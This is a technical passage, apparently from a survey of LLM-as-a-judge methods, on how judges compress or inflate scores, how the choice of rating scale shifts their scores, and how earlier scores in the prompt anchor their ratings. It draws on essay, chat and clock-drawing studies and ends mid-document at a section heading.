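To find out whether a judge compresses its scores, researchers often group answers by their human score and check how the judge scored each group. This can show compression where there is none, because human scores contain errors too.

Suppose the human scores average 7, and half of their variance is real quality and half is error. Some of the answers that people scored 9 are excellent, while others are merely good and got a generous rater. Their true quality averages 8. A perfect judge would therefore give this group an average of 8 and look one point too severe. It would give the answers that people scored 5 an average of 6 and look one point too lenient. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If we plot the perfect judge's scores against the human ones, the slope is

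slope = variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of human error)

or 0.5 in this example, although the judge doesn't compress anything.

In Sunkavalli's audit of Brazilian essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score on the weakest fifth of the essays and 216 below it on the strongest fifth. Sunkavalli treats these figures as upper bounds on the compression, because each essay had only one human score, which was used both to sort the essays and to check the judges. The audit was pre-registered, with its hypotheses and methods fixed in advance, but this analysis was exploratory.

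To allow for regression to the mean, Sunkavalli used 1,400 English essays, each scored by two trained raters. Sunkavalli grouped the essays by the first rater's scores, then compared the judges' scores with the second rater's. The grouping doesn't depend on the second rater's errors, so a judge without compression should differ from that rater by about the same amount in every group. All 11 judges tested showed compression on two of the four essay sets. There was none on the third, and on the fourth, which consisted of long narratives, the typical judge spread its scores too widely. Compression therefore occurs on some essays but can't be assumed for a new kind of text.

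Rounding human scores up can also make a judge look more severe. In a set of essays by English learners used by Rao and Callison-Burch, nearly half of the average human ratings fell exactly halfway between two levels. They rounded these ratings up, which raised the human scores by about a quarter of a level on average. Rounding doesn't explain the whole gap, since 36% of the human labels were in the top two levels and no LLM judge put more than about 4% of its ratings there.

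Central tendency is hard to establish for the same reasons. An imperfect rater will seem to avoid the extremes, because a mistake at either end of the scale can only be towards the middle. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had models score drawings of clocks, a common test for cognitive impairment, from 0 to 5. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a reference score of 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 with a reference score of 5. Image models trained on human-scored drawings also erred towards the middle, on 25.6% of drawings compared with GPT-5's 34.0%, a statistically significant but modest difference.

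GPT-5 also gave a 5 to 26 of the 100 drawings with a reference score of 4, more than the 22 it gave to drawings with a reference score of 5. It may have applied different criteria for a perfect clock, since a general tendency to avoid the top score should have produced even fewer 5s among the weaker drawings. When Zhang and colleagues added 30 scored examples to the prompt, GPT-5 matched the reference score for 52% of the 5s, up from 22%, but for only 41% of the 0s, up from 35%.

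A judge can also exaggerate differences. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared a judge with one human rater on code before and after an AI model cleaned it up. Both preferred the cleaned-up version in nearly every pair, but the judge's gap between the two versions was 2.8 times as large as the human's.

Sunkavalli's check with two human raters used only essays. To show that chat scores are compressed, a study would need at least two independent human ratings of each chatbot answer.

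### Leniency in people and models

Human raters bunch their scores too. On five-point scales for rating employees, managers rarely use the lowest two levels and give most people the middle level or the one above it. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, a discussion paper from the labour-economics network IZA, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) tested whether GPT-5-mini bunches its ratings in the same way. As remedies, they tried having it rate several people in one prompt and telling it what share of people should get each score.

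The researchers began with the chief executives of the large American companies in the S&P 500. Rating them one at a time from 1 ("unsatisfactory") to 5 ("outstanding"), GPT-5-mini gave about 60% of them a 3 and almost none a 1. The researchers then told it to give a 1 to the worst 20%, a 2 to the next 20%, and so on. It gave a 1 to only 0.2% and a 2 to 3.4%, and the average rating rose from 3.41 to 3.57. Rating five executives in one prompt spread the scores more, but even when told to use the same 20% shares, the model gave only 0.8% a 1.

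The remedies worked better on job applications. GPT-5-mini wrote applications at five levels of quality, then rated them in a separate run without being shown the intended levels. When the prompt contained five applications and prescribed the share that should receive each score, about 20% received each one. Rating five together also made the ratings more accurate. On the ordinary scale, their average distance from the intended level fell from 0.75 to 0.51 points. Prescribing the shares spread the scores out but had no clear effect on accuracy. Some of the apparent leniency may have come from the writing, since a model asked for an application from the bottom 20% may produce one that isn't very bad.

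In the last experiment, raters scored workers who had typed out text from blurry images. The rater saw a worker's result on one page out of ten, along with the average and spread of all workers' results. With this information and the prescribed shares, GPT-5-mini showed neither leniency nor central tendency, even when it rated workers one at a time. When the rating determined the worker's bonus, human supervisors with the same information gave ratings almost 10 points higher out of 100, while GPT-5-mini's ratings did not change.

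Concern for the person being rated therefore explains some human leniency but not the model's. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that models learn leniency from their training text, in which harsh appraisals are rare. The results also suggest that a judge needs to know what is typical, but the MT-Bench instruction doesn't describe how good chatbots' answers usually are. Adding this information might spread chat scores more usefully, though these experiments didn't include chat. Requiring a judge to use each score equally often could do harm, because some answers would get low scores even if all of them were good.

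### Two strong chatbots that mostly get a 9

Suppose a judge grades two strong chatbots as follows.

| | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | 10% | 75% | 15% | 9.05 |
| Chatbot Y | 15% | 75% | 10% | 8.95 |

If their scores on a request are independent, they tie on 59% of requests, X wins 25% and Y wins 16%. The difference between their scores on a single request has a variance of 0.495. For the average gap of 0.1 to equal two standard errors, the evaluator needs

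n = 4 × 0.495 / 0.1² = 198 requests.

MT-Bench has only 160 answers per chatbot. Even with 198 requests, the measured gap has about a 50% chance of exceeding two standard errors. Raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as many requests.

To see how much of this is due to bunching, suppose the scores come from rounding a finer, bell-shaped measure of quality. The percentages in the table then correspond to a lead for X of 0.245 standard deviations, which would take 133 requests to detect with unrounded scores. If the judge bunched its scores further, giving 95% of answers a 9, detecting the same lead would take almost 500 requests.

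| Scores | Ties | Average gap | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not rounded | none | 0.245 standard deviations | 133 |
| 75% get a 9 | 59% | 0.10 points | 198 |
| 95% get a 9 | 90% | 0.03 points | 495 |

All three numbers would be lower if hard requests reduced both chatbots' scores, because part of the noise would then cancel out. The loss comes from giving the same score to answers of different quality, not from the smaller gap itself. If a judge halved every difference, including the random ones, the same number of requests would be needed.

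When two answers get the same top score, no later conversion of the scores can separate them. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) simulated an exam that became increasingly easy for its candidates. As the share with perfect marks rose from 0.2% to 24.7%, the rank correlation between estimated and true ability among the best fifth fell from 0.55 to 0.28. A different scoring model did no better, since no model can distinguish candidates who gave identical answers. An LLM judge has an advantage over such an exam because its score probabilities, if available, may still differ between two answers that both get a 10.

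Adding requests also stops helping at some point, because it averages out differences between requests but not the judge's preferences. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimated how reliably single-answer scores separate chatbots, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In one case, a single judge needed 77 requests to reach 0.75 and could not have reached 0.80 with any number of requests, while two judges needed 30 each to reach 0.75.

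The grading instruction mattered even more. With a generic instruction, differences between chatbots accounted for only 4.8% of the variation in scores on MT-Bench's questions, and reaching 0.80 took 18 judges. MT-Bench's own instruction raised the share to 8.4% and reduced the number of judges needed to three.

### False biases in before-and-after audits

Researchers often test a judge for bias by having it score the same answer twice, with one thing changed in the prompt. The ends of the scale can distort the result. Suppose the change has no systematic effect and moves each score up or down by one point at random. An answer that started at 7 will change by 0 on average. An answer that started at 10 can only stay there or drop to 9, so it will change by −0.5 on average. If 60% of the answers started at 10, the average score would drop by 0.3 points, and the researchers might report a bias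 that doesn't exist. The ceiling can also hide a real bias, since a change that favours an answer can't raise a score of 10.

Sorting answers by their first score introduces regression to the mean. An answer that scored unusually high the first time will probably score lower the second time, whatever the prompt contains. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), which studies how models revise forecasts, describes two older remedies. Researchers can compare the change with the average of the two scores instead of the first score, or divide it by the largest possible change. With the second remedy, moving from 8 to 9 on a ten-point scale would count as half of the possible gain.

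Another remedy is a Tobit model, a form of regression that treats a top score as "this much or more". *The As-If Machine* (2026) used Tobit models in two experiments on people's attitudes to policy risks. In one, the treatment raised the share of participants at the top of the scale by 7 to 11 percentage points, and the Tobit estimates were larger than those from ordinary regression. In the other, the check gave no sign that a ceiling had hidden an effect.

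A ceiling doesn't explain every drop in scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined judges whose scores on a five-point scale fell when the prompt included an earlier score. Before adjusting for model and type of task, scores that started near 5 fell more, as expected with a ceiling. But scores that started further from the top also fell, by an average of 0.23 points.

The same problem occurs when a judge avoids the bottom of the scale. *CoMPASS* (2026) measures how far chatbots encourage users to treat them as friends or partners by comparing their scores in test conversations with their scores in control conversations. One of its two judges rarely gave a 0, so its average for the controls was 1.21, compared with 0.29 for the other judge. This left less room for the test conversations to score higher, and 8 of the 24 effects were negative, compared with 1 of 24 under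 the other judge. The two judges still ranked the chatbots almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

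## Does a one-to-ten scale give different judgments from other scales?

A longer scale lets a judge make finer distinctions between good answers, but the extra numbers help only if the judge uses them consistently. Psychologists studied this trade-off in human raters long before LLM judges existed.

### Five, seven and ten points in human ratings

In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person rated the same five aspects of the service, such as its promptness, on eleven scales. Ten of the scales had from 2 to 11 points, and the other ran from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of the participants filled in the questionnaire again.

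The correlation between a person's first and second ratings was lowest on the scales with two to four points, at 0.86 to 0.89. It was 0.91 on five points, 0.93 on both seven and ten, and 0.90 on the 101-point scale. The differences between five, seven and ten points were not statistically significant. Ratings on each of these three scales had a correlation of 0.87 with people's overall verdict on the shop or restaurant.

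People found the ten-point scale about as easy to use as the five-point one, but rated it higher for letting them express their feelings, at 76 out of 100 compared with 64.

Older studies differ on how much the number of points affects a scale's reliability. Preston and Colman list several in which it had hardly any effect, and others in which reliability improved up to about seven points and then levelled off.

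The scale can also shift the average rating. *Do Data Characteristics Change According to the Number of Scale Points Used?* (Dawes, 2008) compared three groups of 185 to 300 people who answered the same eight questions by telephone, using a five-point, seven-point or ten-point scale. After conversion to a score out of ten, the five-point and seven-point scales gave the same average, while the ten-point average was 0.3 points lower. The spread and shape of the ratings barely differed. A company that switched from five points to ten might therefore see its average satisfaction score fall slightly even if its customers were just as happy.

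Choosing between a five-point and a ten-point scale makes little difference to human ratings. It may affect LLM judges more, because their bias toward particular numbers can change with the range.

### Twelve people and six judges on three scales

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, twelve graduate students and six LLM judges scored the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The LLM judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-7B. All raters could give fractional scores, such as 4.5. The students used each scale in a separate session, about a week or more apart.

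For each item, the researchers averaged the students' scores and the judges' scores separately. They measured how well the two averages matched with the absolute-agreement version of the ICC. They also calculated the average difference between people and judges as a share of the scale.

| Scale | ICC, all 150 items | Average difference, all items | ICC, 25 MT-Bench items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% | 0.517 |
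| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% | 0.570 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% | 0.470 |

Over all the items, people and LLM judges agreed best on the 0-to-5 scale and worst on the 0-to-10 scale. The effect is small in practice, as the average difference between their scores rose from 11.1% to 12.2%, or about a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale.

Some of the drop on 0 to 10 may come from the students rather than the LLM judges. The judges agreed with one another slightly better on 0 to 10 (ICC 0.950) than on 0 to 5 (0.944), while the students agreed slightly less well on 0 to 10 (0.941) than on 0 to 5 (0.957). The students' difference was mainly among the six men, whose ICC was 0.836 on 0 to 10 and 0.904 on 0 to 5. The six women's ICC was about 0.93 on both scales.

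Five of the six judges agreed least with the students on the 0-to-10 scale. This is weaker evidence than six independent comparisons would give, because all six comparisons used the same human scores, and anything odd in those scores would affect every result. The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of scale. On 0 to 10, the ICC with the students ranged from 0.592 for Mistral-7B to 0.760 for GPT-4o.

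The overall result is weak evidence about chat, because only 25 of the 150 items were MT-Bench answers. For most of the others, raters judged things like the similarity of two sentences, the toxicity of a comment or the quality of a news summary. On MT-Bench, the 0-to-10 scale had the highest ICC, at 0.570, compared with 0.517 for 0 to 5 and 0.470 for 0 to 100. On each of the other five benchmarks, 0 to 10 had the lowest ICC of the three scales.

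Twenty-five answers are too few to establish that 0 to 10 is better for chat. The study gives no confidence intervals, but a standard approximation puts the 95% interval for 0.570 at roughly 0.24 to 0.78, which includes the other two values. The same 25 answers were scored on all three scales, so the differences are somewhat more certain than this interval suggests. If each scale had a separate set of answers, it would take about 1,400 answers per scale for the gap between 0.570 and 0.517 to equal two standard errors.

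With only 25 items, one unusual answer can noticeably change the ICC. One MT-Bench question was about how much a startup would invest in its third year after investing $8,000 in its first and half as much in its second. The chatbot halved the amount again and answered $2,000. People gave its answers an average of 4.46 on the 0-to-5 scale, while the judges gave them 2.60. This is also a mathematics question, so not all of the items test open-ended chat.

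The judges are no longer current, and they all ran without extended reasoning. Unlike the original MT-Bench instruction, their MT-Bench prompt also described five levels of quality, from "poor" to "excellent".

### How the ICC can change when the order doesn't

A higher ICC on one scale doesn't necessarily mean the judge ranks answers better on it, because the judge may just be less lenient there. Suppose people score four answers 50, 60, 70 and 80 out of 100. If a judge scores every answer 5 points too high on one scale and 15 points too high on another, the ICC falls from 0.93 to 0.60, but an evaluator who only wanted to rank the answers could use either scale.

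The ICC also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. If people had scored the four answers 62, 64, 66 and 68, and the judge were again 5 points too lenient on each, the ICC would be 0.35. A narrow range of quality probably explains much of the low ICC on MT-Bench. With scores from 0 to 10, people and judges differed by an average of 7.8% of the scale on MT-Bench, the smallest difference on any of the six benchmarks. On sentence similarity they differed by 11.4%, yet the ICC was 0.878.

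Each judge's scores were also compared across scales, this time using all the items in each benchmark. After conversion to a common range, the average ICC between a judge's scores on the three scales was 0.95 for toxic comments but only 0.74 for MT-Bench. On MT-Bench, the ICC was 0.87 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.48 for the much smaller Mistral-7B.

Some of this inconsistency may be due to chance rather than the scale, because the judges ran at temperature 1 and could have given different scores on a second run with the same scale. Separating the two effects would have required repeating each scale and comparing the results.

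### The same answers on thirteen scales

Kim and colleagues tested a wider variety of scales, with GPT-5-mini as the main judge. Their prompt asked it to assess each answer for "correctness, completeness, and quality" and to return only a number. The request, the answer and the rest of the prompt stayed the same while the range changed. Some of the thirteen ranges were ordinary, such as 0 to 10. Others were deliberately strange, such as 0.74 to 1.48. The team converted every score to a common range:

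rescaled score = 100 × (score − lowest possible score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

The table shows the average rescaled scores on six of the thirteen ranges for three sets of open-ended requests. The sets are the 500 difficult chat requests in Arena-Hard, 256 requests from real users in WildBench, and 555 writing tasks from WritingBench.

| Scale | Arena-Hard | WildBench | WritingBench |
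|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 97.4 | 85.3 | 89.9 |
| 0 to 10 | 93.3 | 81.9 | 84.5 |
| 0 to 100 | 93.3 | 83.4 | 85.9 |
| −5 to 5 | 97.6 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 88.3 | 77.3 | 79.6 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 89.9 | 76.0 | 79.9 |

Converted to a 100-point scale, the judge's averages were 3 to 5 points lower on the 0-to-10 scale than on the 0-to-5 scale. Dawes found that people's averages also dropped, by about 3 points. Rounding may explain part of the judge's drop. A judge that uses only whole numbers and thinks an answer deserves 93 out of 100 would give it a 5 on the shorter scale, which converts to 100, and a 9 on the longer one, which converts to 90.

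Rounding can't explain all the differences, because the choice of numbers also affects the scores. The −5 to 5 scale has eleven whole numbers, just like 0 to 10, but its averages were 4 to 7 points higher. GPT-5-mini may associate negative scores with failure and so rarely use the lower half of the scale.

On a scale of 0 to 5, GPT-5-mini gave the top score to 78.9% of the 2,284 answers in the six main benchmarks, which include mathematics, science and coding. The share was probably higher on Arena-Hard, where the average score was equivalent to 97.4 out of 100. If the judge used only whole numbers, that average means at least 87% of the answers got a 5.

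Kim and colleagues also measured the share of answers whose rescaled score differed by more than 10 points from their rescaled score on the 0-to-5 scale. For the 0-to-10 scale, the share was 6.2% on Arena-Hard, 13.7% on WildBench and 9.0% on WritingBench. For the 0.74-to-1.48 scale, the shares were 28.8%, 41.4% and 42.7%, respectively.

The low shares for 0 to 10 are slightly misleading because they leave out changes of exactly 10 points. For example, an answer that gets a 5 on the first scale and a 9 on the second drops from 100 to 90 after rescaling. The average on Arena-Hard fell by 4.1 points, and the few larger changes can't account for all of that. If the judge used only whole numbers, at least a fifth of the answers must have dropped by exactly 10 points.

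On average across the twelve alternative ranges, 23.1% of WildBench scores and 20.7% of WritingBench scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 7.3% for a set of mathematics problems and 9.9% for Arena-Hard. The mathematics scores probably moved less because a judge has less room to vary its score when an answer is clearly right or wrong. Arena-Hard scores may have been more stable than those for the other open-ended sets because so many of them were at the top of the scale.

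The language of the prompt also mattered, but mainly on the unusual scales. When Kim and colleagues translated the judge's instructions into Korean, the share of Arena-Hard scores that moved by more than 10 points rose from 28.8% to 53.8% on the 0.74-to-1.48 scale but stayed about the same on the 0-to-10 scale.

The study has no human ratings of the open-ended answers, so it can't show whether 97.4 or 93.3 is closer to what people would have given. GPT-5-mini was also scoring its own answers in this experiment, and self-preference may have raised the scores it gave.

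The team set the temperature to 0 but did not report a second run on the same scale to measure how much scores vary between runs. Hosted models can give different outputs even at temperature 0, so some of the changes in individual scores may be noise. Noise is less likely to explain the shifts in the averages, which cover hundreds of answers. In another part of the study, GPT-5-mini's Arena-Hard answers averaged 96.4 on the 0-to-5 scale, one point below the figure in the table. The drops of 7 to 10 points on the strangest scales are much larger than that one-point difference.

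Kim and colleagues also compared seventeen judges on science and mathematics questions, using only two ranges, 0 to 5 and 0.74 to 1.48. The share of scores that moved by more than 10 points was 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus, 12.7% for GPT-5.4, 22.7% for GPT-5-mini, 94.0% for Llama-3.1-70B and 99.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Stronger judges tended to be less sensitive to the range, with exceptions such as Qwen3-8B, which was less sensitive than the larger Qwen3-32B. Only GPT-5-mini also graded on 0 to 10, so the comparison most relevant to chat comes from a single judge.

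### A favourite number just below the maximum

The largest changes came from ranges whose top score is slightly above a number the judge likes to use. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave a 7.0 to 58.5% of the answers. The scale is one point wide, so a 7.0 converts to

100 × (7.0 − 6.2) / (7.2 − 6.2) = 80.

On a scale from 6 to 7, where 7 converts to 100, the LLM judge gave 77.9% of the answers a 7.0. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 97.1% of the converted Arena-Hard scores differed by more than 10 points from those on a scale from 0 to 5.

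An awkward maximum does no harm if the judge often gives a number close enough to it. On a scale from 1.3 to 2.04, GPT-5-mini often gave 2.0, which converts to 95 out of 100 because it is only 0.04 below the maximum on a scale 0.74 wide. On a scale from 3.7 to 4.7, by contrast, its most common score was 4.6, which converts to 90.

A gap of the same size matters much less on a wider scale. A score 0.2 below the maximum loses 20 points out of 100 if the scale is one point wide, but 2 points if it runs from 0 to 10. Kim and colleagues saw this when they kept the bottom of the scale at 0.74 and raised the top. The share of scores that moved more than 10 points from their values on the 0-to-100 scale fell from 16.0% when the top was 1.48 to 9.6% when it was 15.74.

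Few evaluators would choose a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, but a milder version of the problem could occur on ordinary scales. Suppose two judges using a one-to-ten scale think equally highly of an excellent answer, but one gives it a 10 and the other gives it a 9 because they never score higher. When the scores are converted to a 0-to-100 scale, the first becomes 100 and the second becomes 89.

### Telling the judge when to give the maximum

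Kim and colleagues tried two additions to the prompt. The first was a list of every allowed score, such as 6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2. The second was an instruction to give the maximum to "a fully correct, perfect answer", the minimum to a completely incorrect one, and scores in between to partially correct ones. The table shows the share of scores on the 6.2-to-7.2 scale that differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0-to-5 scale.

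| Benchmark | Original prompt | List of allowed scores | Maximum explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 64.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 93.7% | 81.1% | 28.6% |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 97.1% | 93.7% | 71.6% |

Explaining the maximum score almost solved the problem for mathematics but solved little of it for chat. GPT-5-mini gave the maximum to 95.4% of the mathematics solutions but only 24.2% of the Arena-Hard answers, probably because chat answers have no clear standard of perfection. The instruction worked better on the less awkward range of 0.74 to 1.48, where it halved the share for Arena-Hard from 28.8% to 14.1%.

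Kim and colleagues tested whether the instruction moved scores closer to those on the 0-to-5 scale, where most Arena-Hard answers got full marks. The experiment does not show that the instruction makes scores more accurate. Telling a judge to use the maximum more freely could make scores consistent across scales and still leave the judge unable to separate good answers from excellent ones. Kim and colleagues did not try the instruction on 0-to-10 or 1-to-10 scales.

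### Does the scale change which chatbot wins?

Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade the answers of eight models on six of the scales, including 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The models ranked in the same order on all six scales, both for Arena-Hard and for mathematics.

This was a fairly easy test because most of the models were far apart. On the 0-to-5 scale, their Arena-Hard averages ranged from 42.3 for Llama-3.1-8B to 96.4 for GPT-5-mini. The closest pair was GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-12B, at 71.3 and 69.3. Their order also held on every scale, although the gap varied from 1.3 points on the 0.74-to-1.48 scale to 4.4 points on the −2.35-to-7.85 scale. The experiment doesn't show how the choice of scale would affect the ranking of several strong chatbots whose averages differ by less than a point.

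The scale also affected some of the larger gaps between models. GPT-5-mini led GPT-4o-mini by 25 points on both the 0-to-5 and 0-to-10 scales, but by 21 on the 0-to-100 scale. GPT-5-mini's average was 4 points lower on the 0-to-100 scale than on the 0-to-5 scale, while GPT-4o-mini's was almost the same. A single correction for the change of scale would therefore be wrong for at least one of them.

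To see whether a much finer scale changes the choice between two answers, Wang and colleagues repeated their 1-to-9 test with scores from 1 to 99. When they used the mean of the judge's score distribution, the scale made almost no difference. Accuracy on MT-Bench was 0.3 percentage points lower with the 1-to-99 scale for GPT-4o and 0.2 points lower for Llama-3.1-8B.

Results based on the most probable score were less stable. Moving to the longer scale lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 2.1 points but raised Llama's by 3.2. The extra numbers did not reliably prevent ties either. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's most probable scores tied in 17% of pairs on the shorter scale and 20% on the longer one, presumably because it kept giving the same few scores. These are older judges, but the result is a reason not to assume that a judge will use all 99 available scores.

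### Is any scale best for chat?

There is no good evidence that one ordinary scale is best for grading chat. The only direct comparison with human scores favours 0 to 10, but the sample is too small to rely on. The evidence against very narrow ranges and awkward maximums is much stronger. Evaluators also need to use the same scale for every chatbot they compare, because converting scores afterwards does not make different scales equivalent.

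None of the comparisons with human scores used the one-to-ten scale itself. A 0-to-10 scale has eleven whole numbers and a midpoint of 5, whereas a 1-to-10 scale has ten and a midpoint of 5.5. When ratings are converted to a 0-to-100 scale, the same rating below 10 also gives a lower score on 1 to 10 than on 0 to 10, and the gap is larger for poor answers. An 8 becomes 78 instead of 80, and a 3 becomes 22 instead of 30.

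Renumbering a scale can also change how well a judge's scores match people's. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had small models rate news summaries on five-point scales that started at 0, 1, 2 or 3. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation with human ratings of coherence was 0.38 on 0 to 4, 0.31 on 1 to 5 and 0.43 on 3 to 7. By contrast, the larger Qwen2.5-14B did best on 1 to 5.

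*Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (Lee, Hong and Thorne, 2024), an older study, included the one-to-ten scale. It tested GPT-3.5 and four small open models on criteria that included helpfulness. The judges' scores on a 1-to-5 scale generally matched their own 1-to-10 scores better than they matched their choices among five verbal options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Their yes-or-no verdicts matched the 1-to-10 scores poorly. The study did not test which scale was closer to human ratings.

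## How do other numbers and descriptions in the prompt move the score?

A judge's preference for certain numbers near the end of a range can distort its scores. A grading prompt often contains other numbers too, which may include an earlier score for the same answer, a scored example or a reference answer worth full marks. Any of these can act as an anchor, pulling the judge's score towards it.

The idea of anchoring comes from an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* describes. People watched a wheel of fortune spin, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. They estimated 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. The wheel had nothing to do with the question, yet the estimates moved by 36% of the difference between the two anchors (20 points out of 55).

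Researchers also use "anchored" in a different sense, for a rating scale whose points are described in words. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026) uses a five-point scale of this kind, with examples of the feedback that deserves each score. The judge can use these descriptions to choose a score, whereas the number on the wheel was irrelevant to the question.

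### An earlier score for the same answer

Some AI systems revise a text until a judge passes it, and the judge's prompt may still contain the score from the previous round. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, researchers at the messaging company Infobip tested whether the earlier score changes the new one. They had GPT-5.2 write one answer to each of 20 tasks, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. They asked for competent but unexceptional answers and replaced any that were clearly excellent or poor.

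Eight judges scored the answers from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. The plain prompt contained only the task, the answer and the grading criteria. Another version added that the answer was a revision. The anchored version also gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew this score at random from 0 to 3.99, so it was always a fail and unrelated to the answer's quality, but the prompt presented it as genuine.

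Each judge received every prompt 100 times at each of four temperatures, which makes 192,000 attempted calls. Of these, 185,271 produced a usable score. The table compares the anchored prompt with the plain one.

| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
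| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.00 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.00 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

Scores fell for every judge, though the drop for Llama-3.1-8B could be due to chance. The changes in pass rate for the two larger Llama models could also be due to chance. On a one-to-ten scale, the drops for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 would be about 1.3 and 0.7 points. How many passes are lost depends on how many scores were close to the pass mark. Gemma's average barely moved, but Gemma lost more passes than Llama-3.2-3B, whose average fell more than three times as far.

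The effect also depended on the task. Averaged over the judges, scores fell by about 0.3 points for summaries, creative writing and factual questions, but by only 0.05 for code review. There were only five texts of each kind, so these figures may not hold for other texts, no matter how many times the judges scored those five.

### Which part of the prompt lowered the scores?

The experiment doesn't show that the earlier score alone caused the drop, because the anchored prompt also called the answer a revision and gave an attempt number. On one creative-writing answer, GPT-4.1 averaged 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 when the prompt only mentioned a revision, and 4.36 with the full anchored prompt. Almost a third of the drop therefore appeared without any earlier score in the prompt. To find out how much of the rest came from the earlier score, the researchers would need to test a similar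 prompt that replaces that score with an irrelevant number.

The value of the earlier score hardly seemed to matter when GPT-4.1 judged the same creative-writing answer. With the plain prompt, it gave a 93% probability to "5" as the first digit of its score. With the anchored prompt, it gave almost 100% to "4", whether the earlier score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. If the judge were simply being pulled towards the earlier score, a 1.0 should have lowered its rating more than a 3.9. However, the judge used decimals, as its average of 4.36 shows, and a change from 4.2 to 4.5 would not have affected the first digit.

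The value did matter when GPT-4.1 scored a summary. Each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by 0.27 points, which is similar to the 36% pull in the wheel experiment. The summary averaged 4.25 with the plain prompt, and the earlier scores averaged 2.48. A 27% pull towards the earlier score predicts an average of

0.73 × 4.25 + 0.27 × 2.48 = 3.77,

and the actual average was 3.82. Ordinary anchoring could therefore explain the result for this summary, while the creative-writing answer looks more like a general reaction to being told that an earlier attempt failed. Since all the earlier scores were fails, the experiment can't show whether a high one would raise the new score.

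### Reasoning first and warning the judge

The researchers tried two remedies on the summary. They told GPT-4.1 either to analyse each criterion before scoring or to ignore earlier scores, attempt numbers and any mention of a revision.

| Instruction | Plain prompt | Anchored prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Reason first | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Ignore the earlier score | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

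Neither instruction reduced the drop. The warning raised the anchored score from 3.82 to 4.04, but it raised the score just as much when there was no earlier score to ignore. It did make the judge's rating about the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, but both ratings were still too low.

The warning worked better when the judge chose a category instead of a score. GPT-4.1 checked whether 219 marketing messages followed the rules. Its accuracy was 76.3% without an earlier label and 68.5% when the prompt included a wrong one. With the warning, it was 74.4% in both cases. Each remedy was tested on only one judge, and the score test used a single text, so we can't tell from these results which instruction would work for chat. Leaving the earlier score out of the prompt avoids the problem.

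### Scores the judge has just written

A judge's own earlier ratings can also act as anchors. If it rates several qualities in one output, it generates the later ratings from text that includes the earlier ones. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) describes an older experiment in which GPT-4 rated news summaries from one to ten for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, in that order. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.32 for human experts.

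Some of that gap arises because the experts rated most summaries as highly consistent, and a narrow range of scores tends to lower a correlation. Better evidence comes from a test in which the team moved coherence within the list. When GPT-3.5 rated coherence first, its coherence scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.40 with the experts' scores, compared with about 0.36 when it rated coherence third or fourth.

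Newer judges show a similar problem. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open models rate stories and news summaries from 1 to 5 on several criteria at once, and changed only the order of the criteria. In 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, the criterion's position had a statistically significant effect on its score. The largest difference between two positions was 0.80 points. Evaluators can avoid this by asking for each criterion in a separate prompt, although that multiplies the number of calls.

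### The order and labels of the score descriptions

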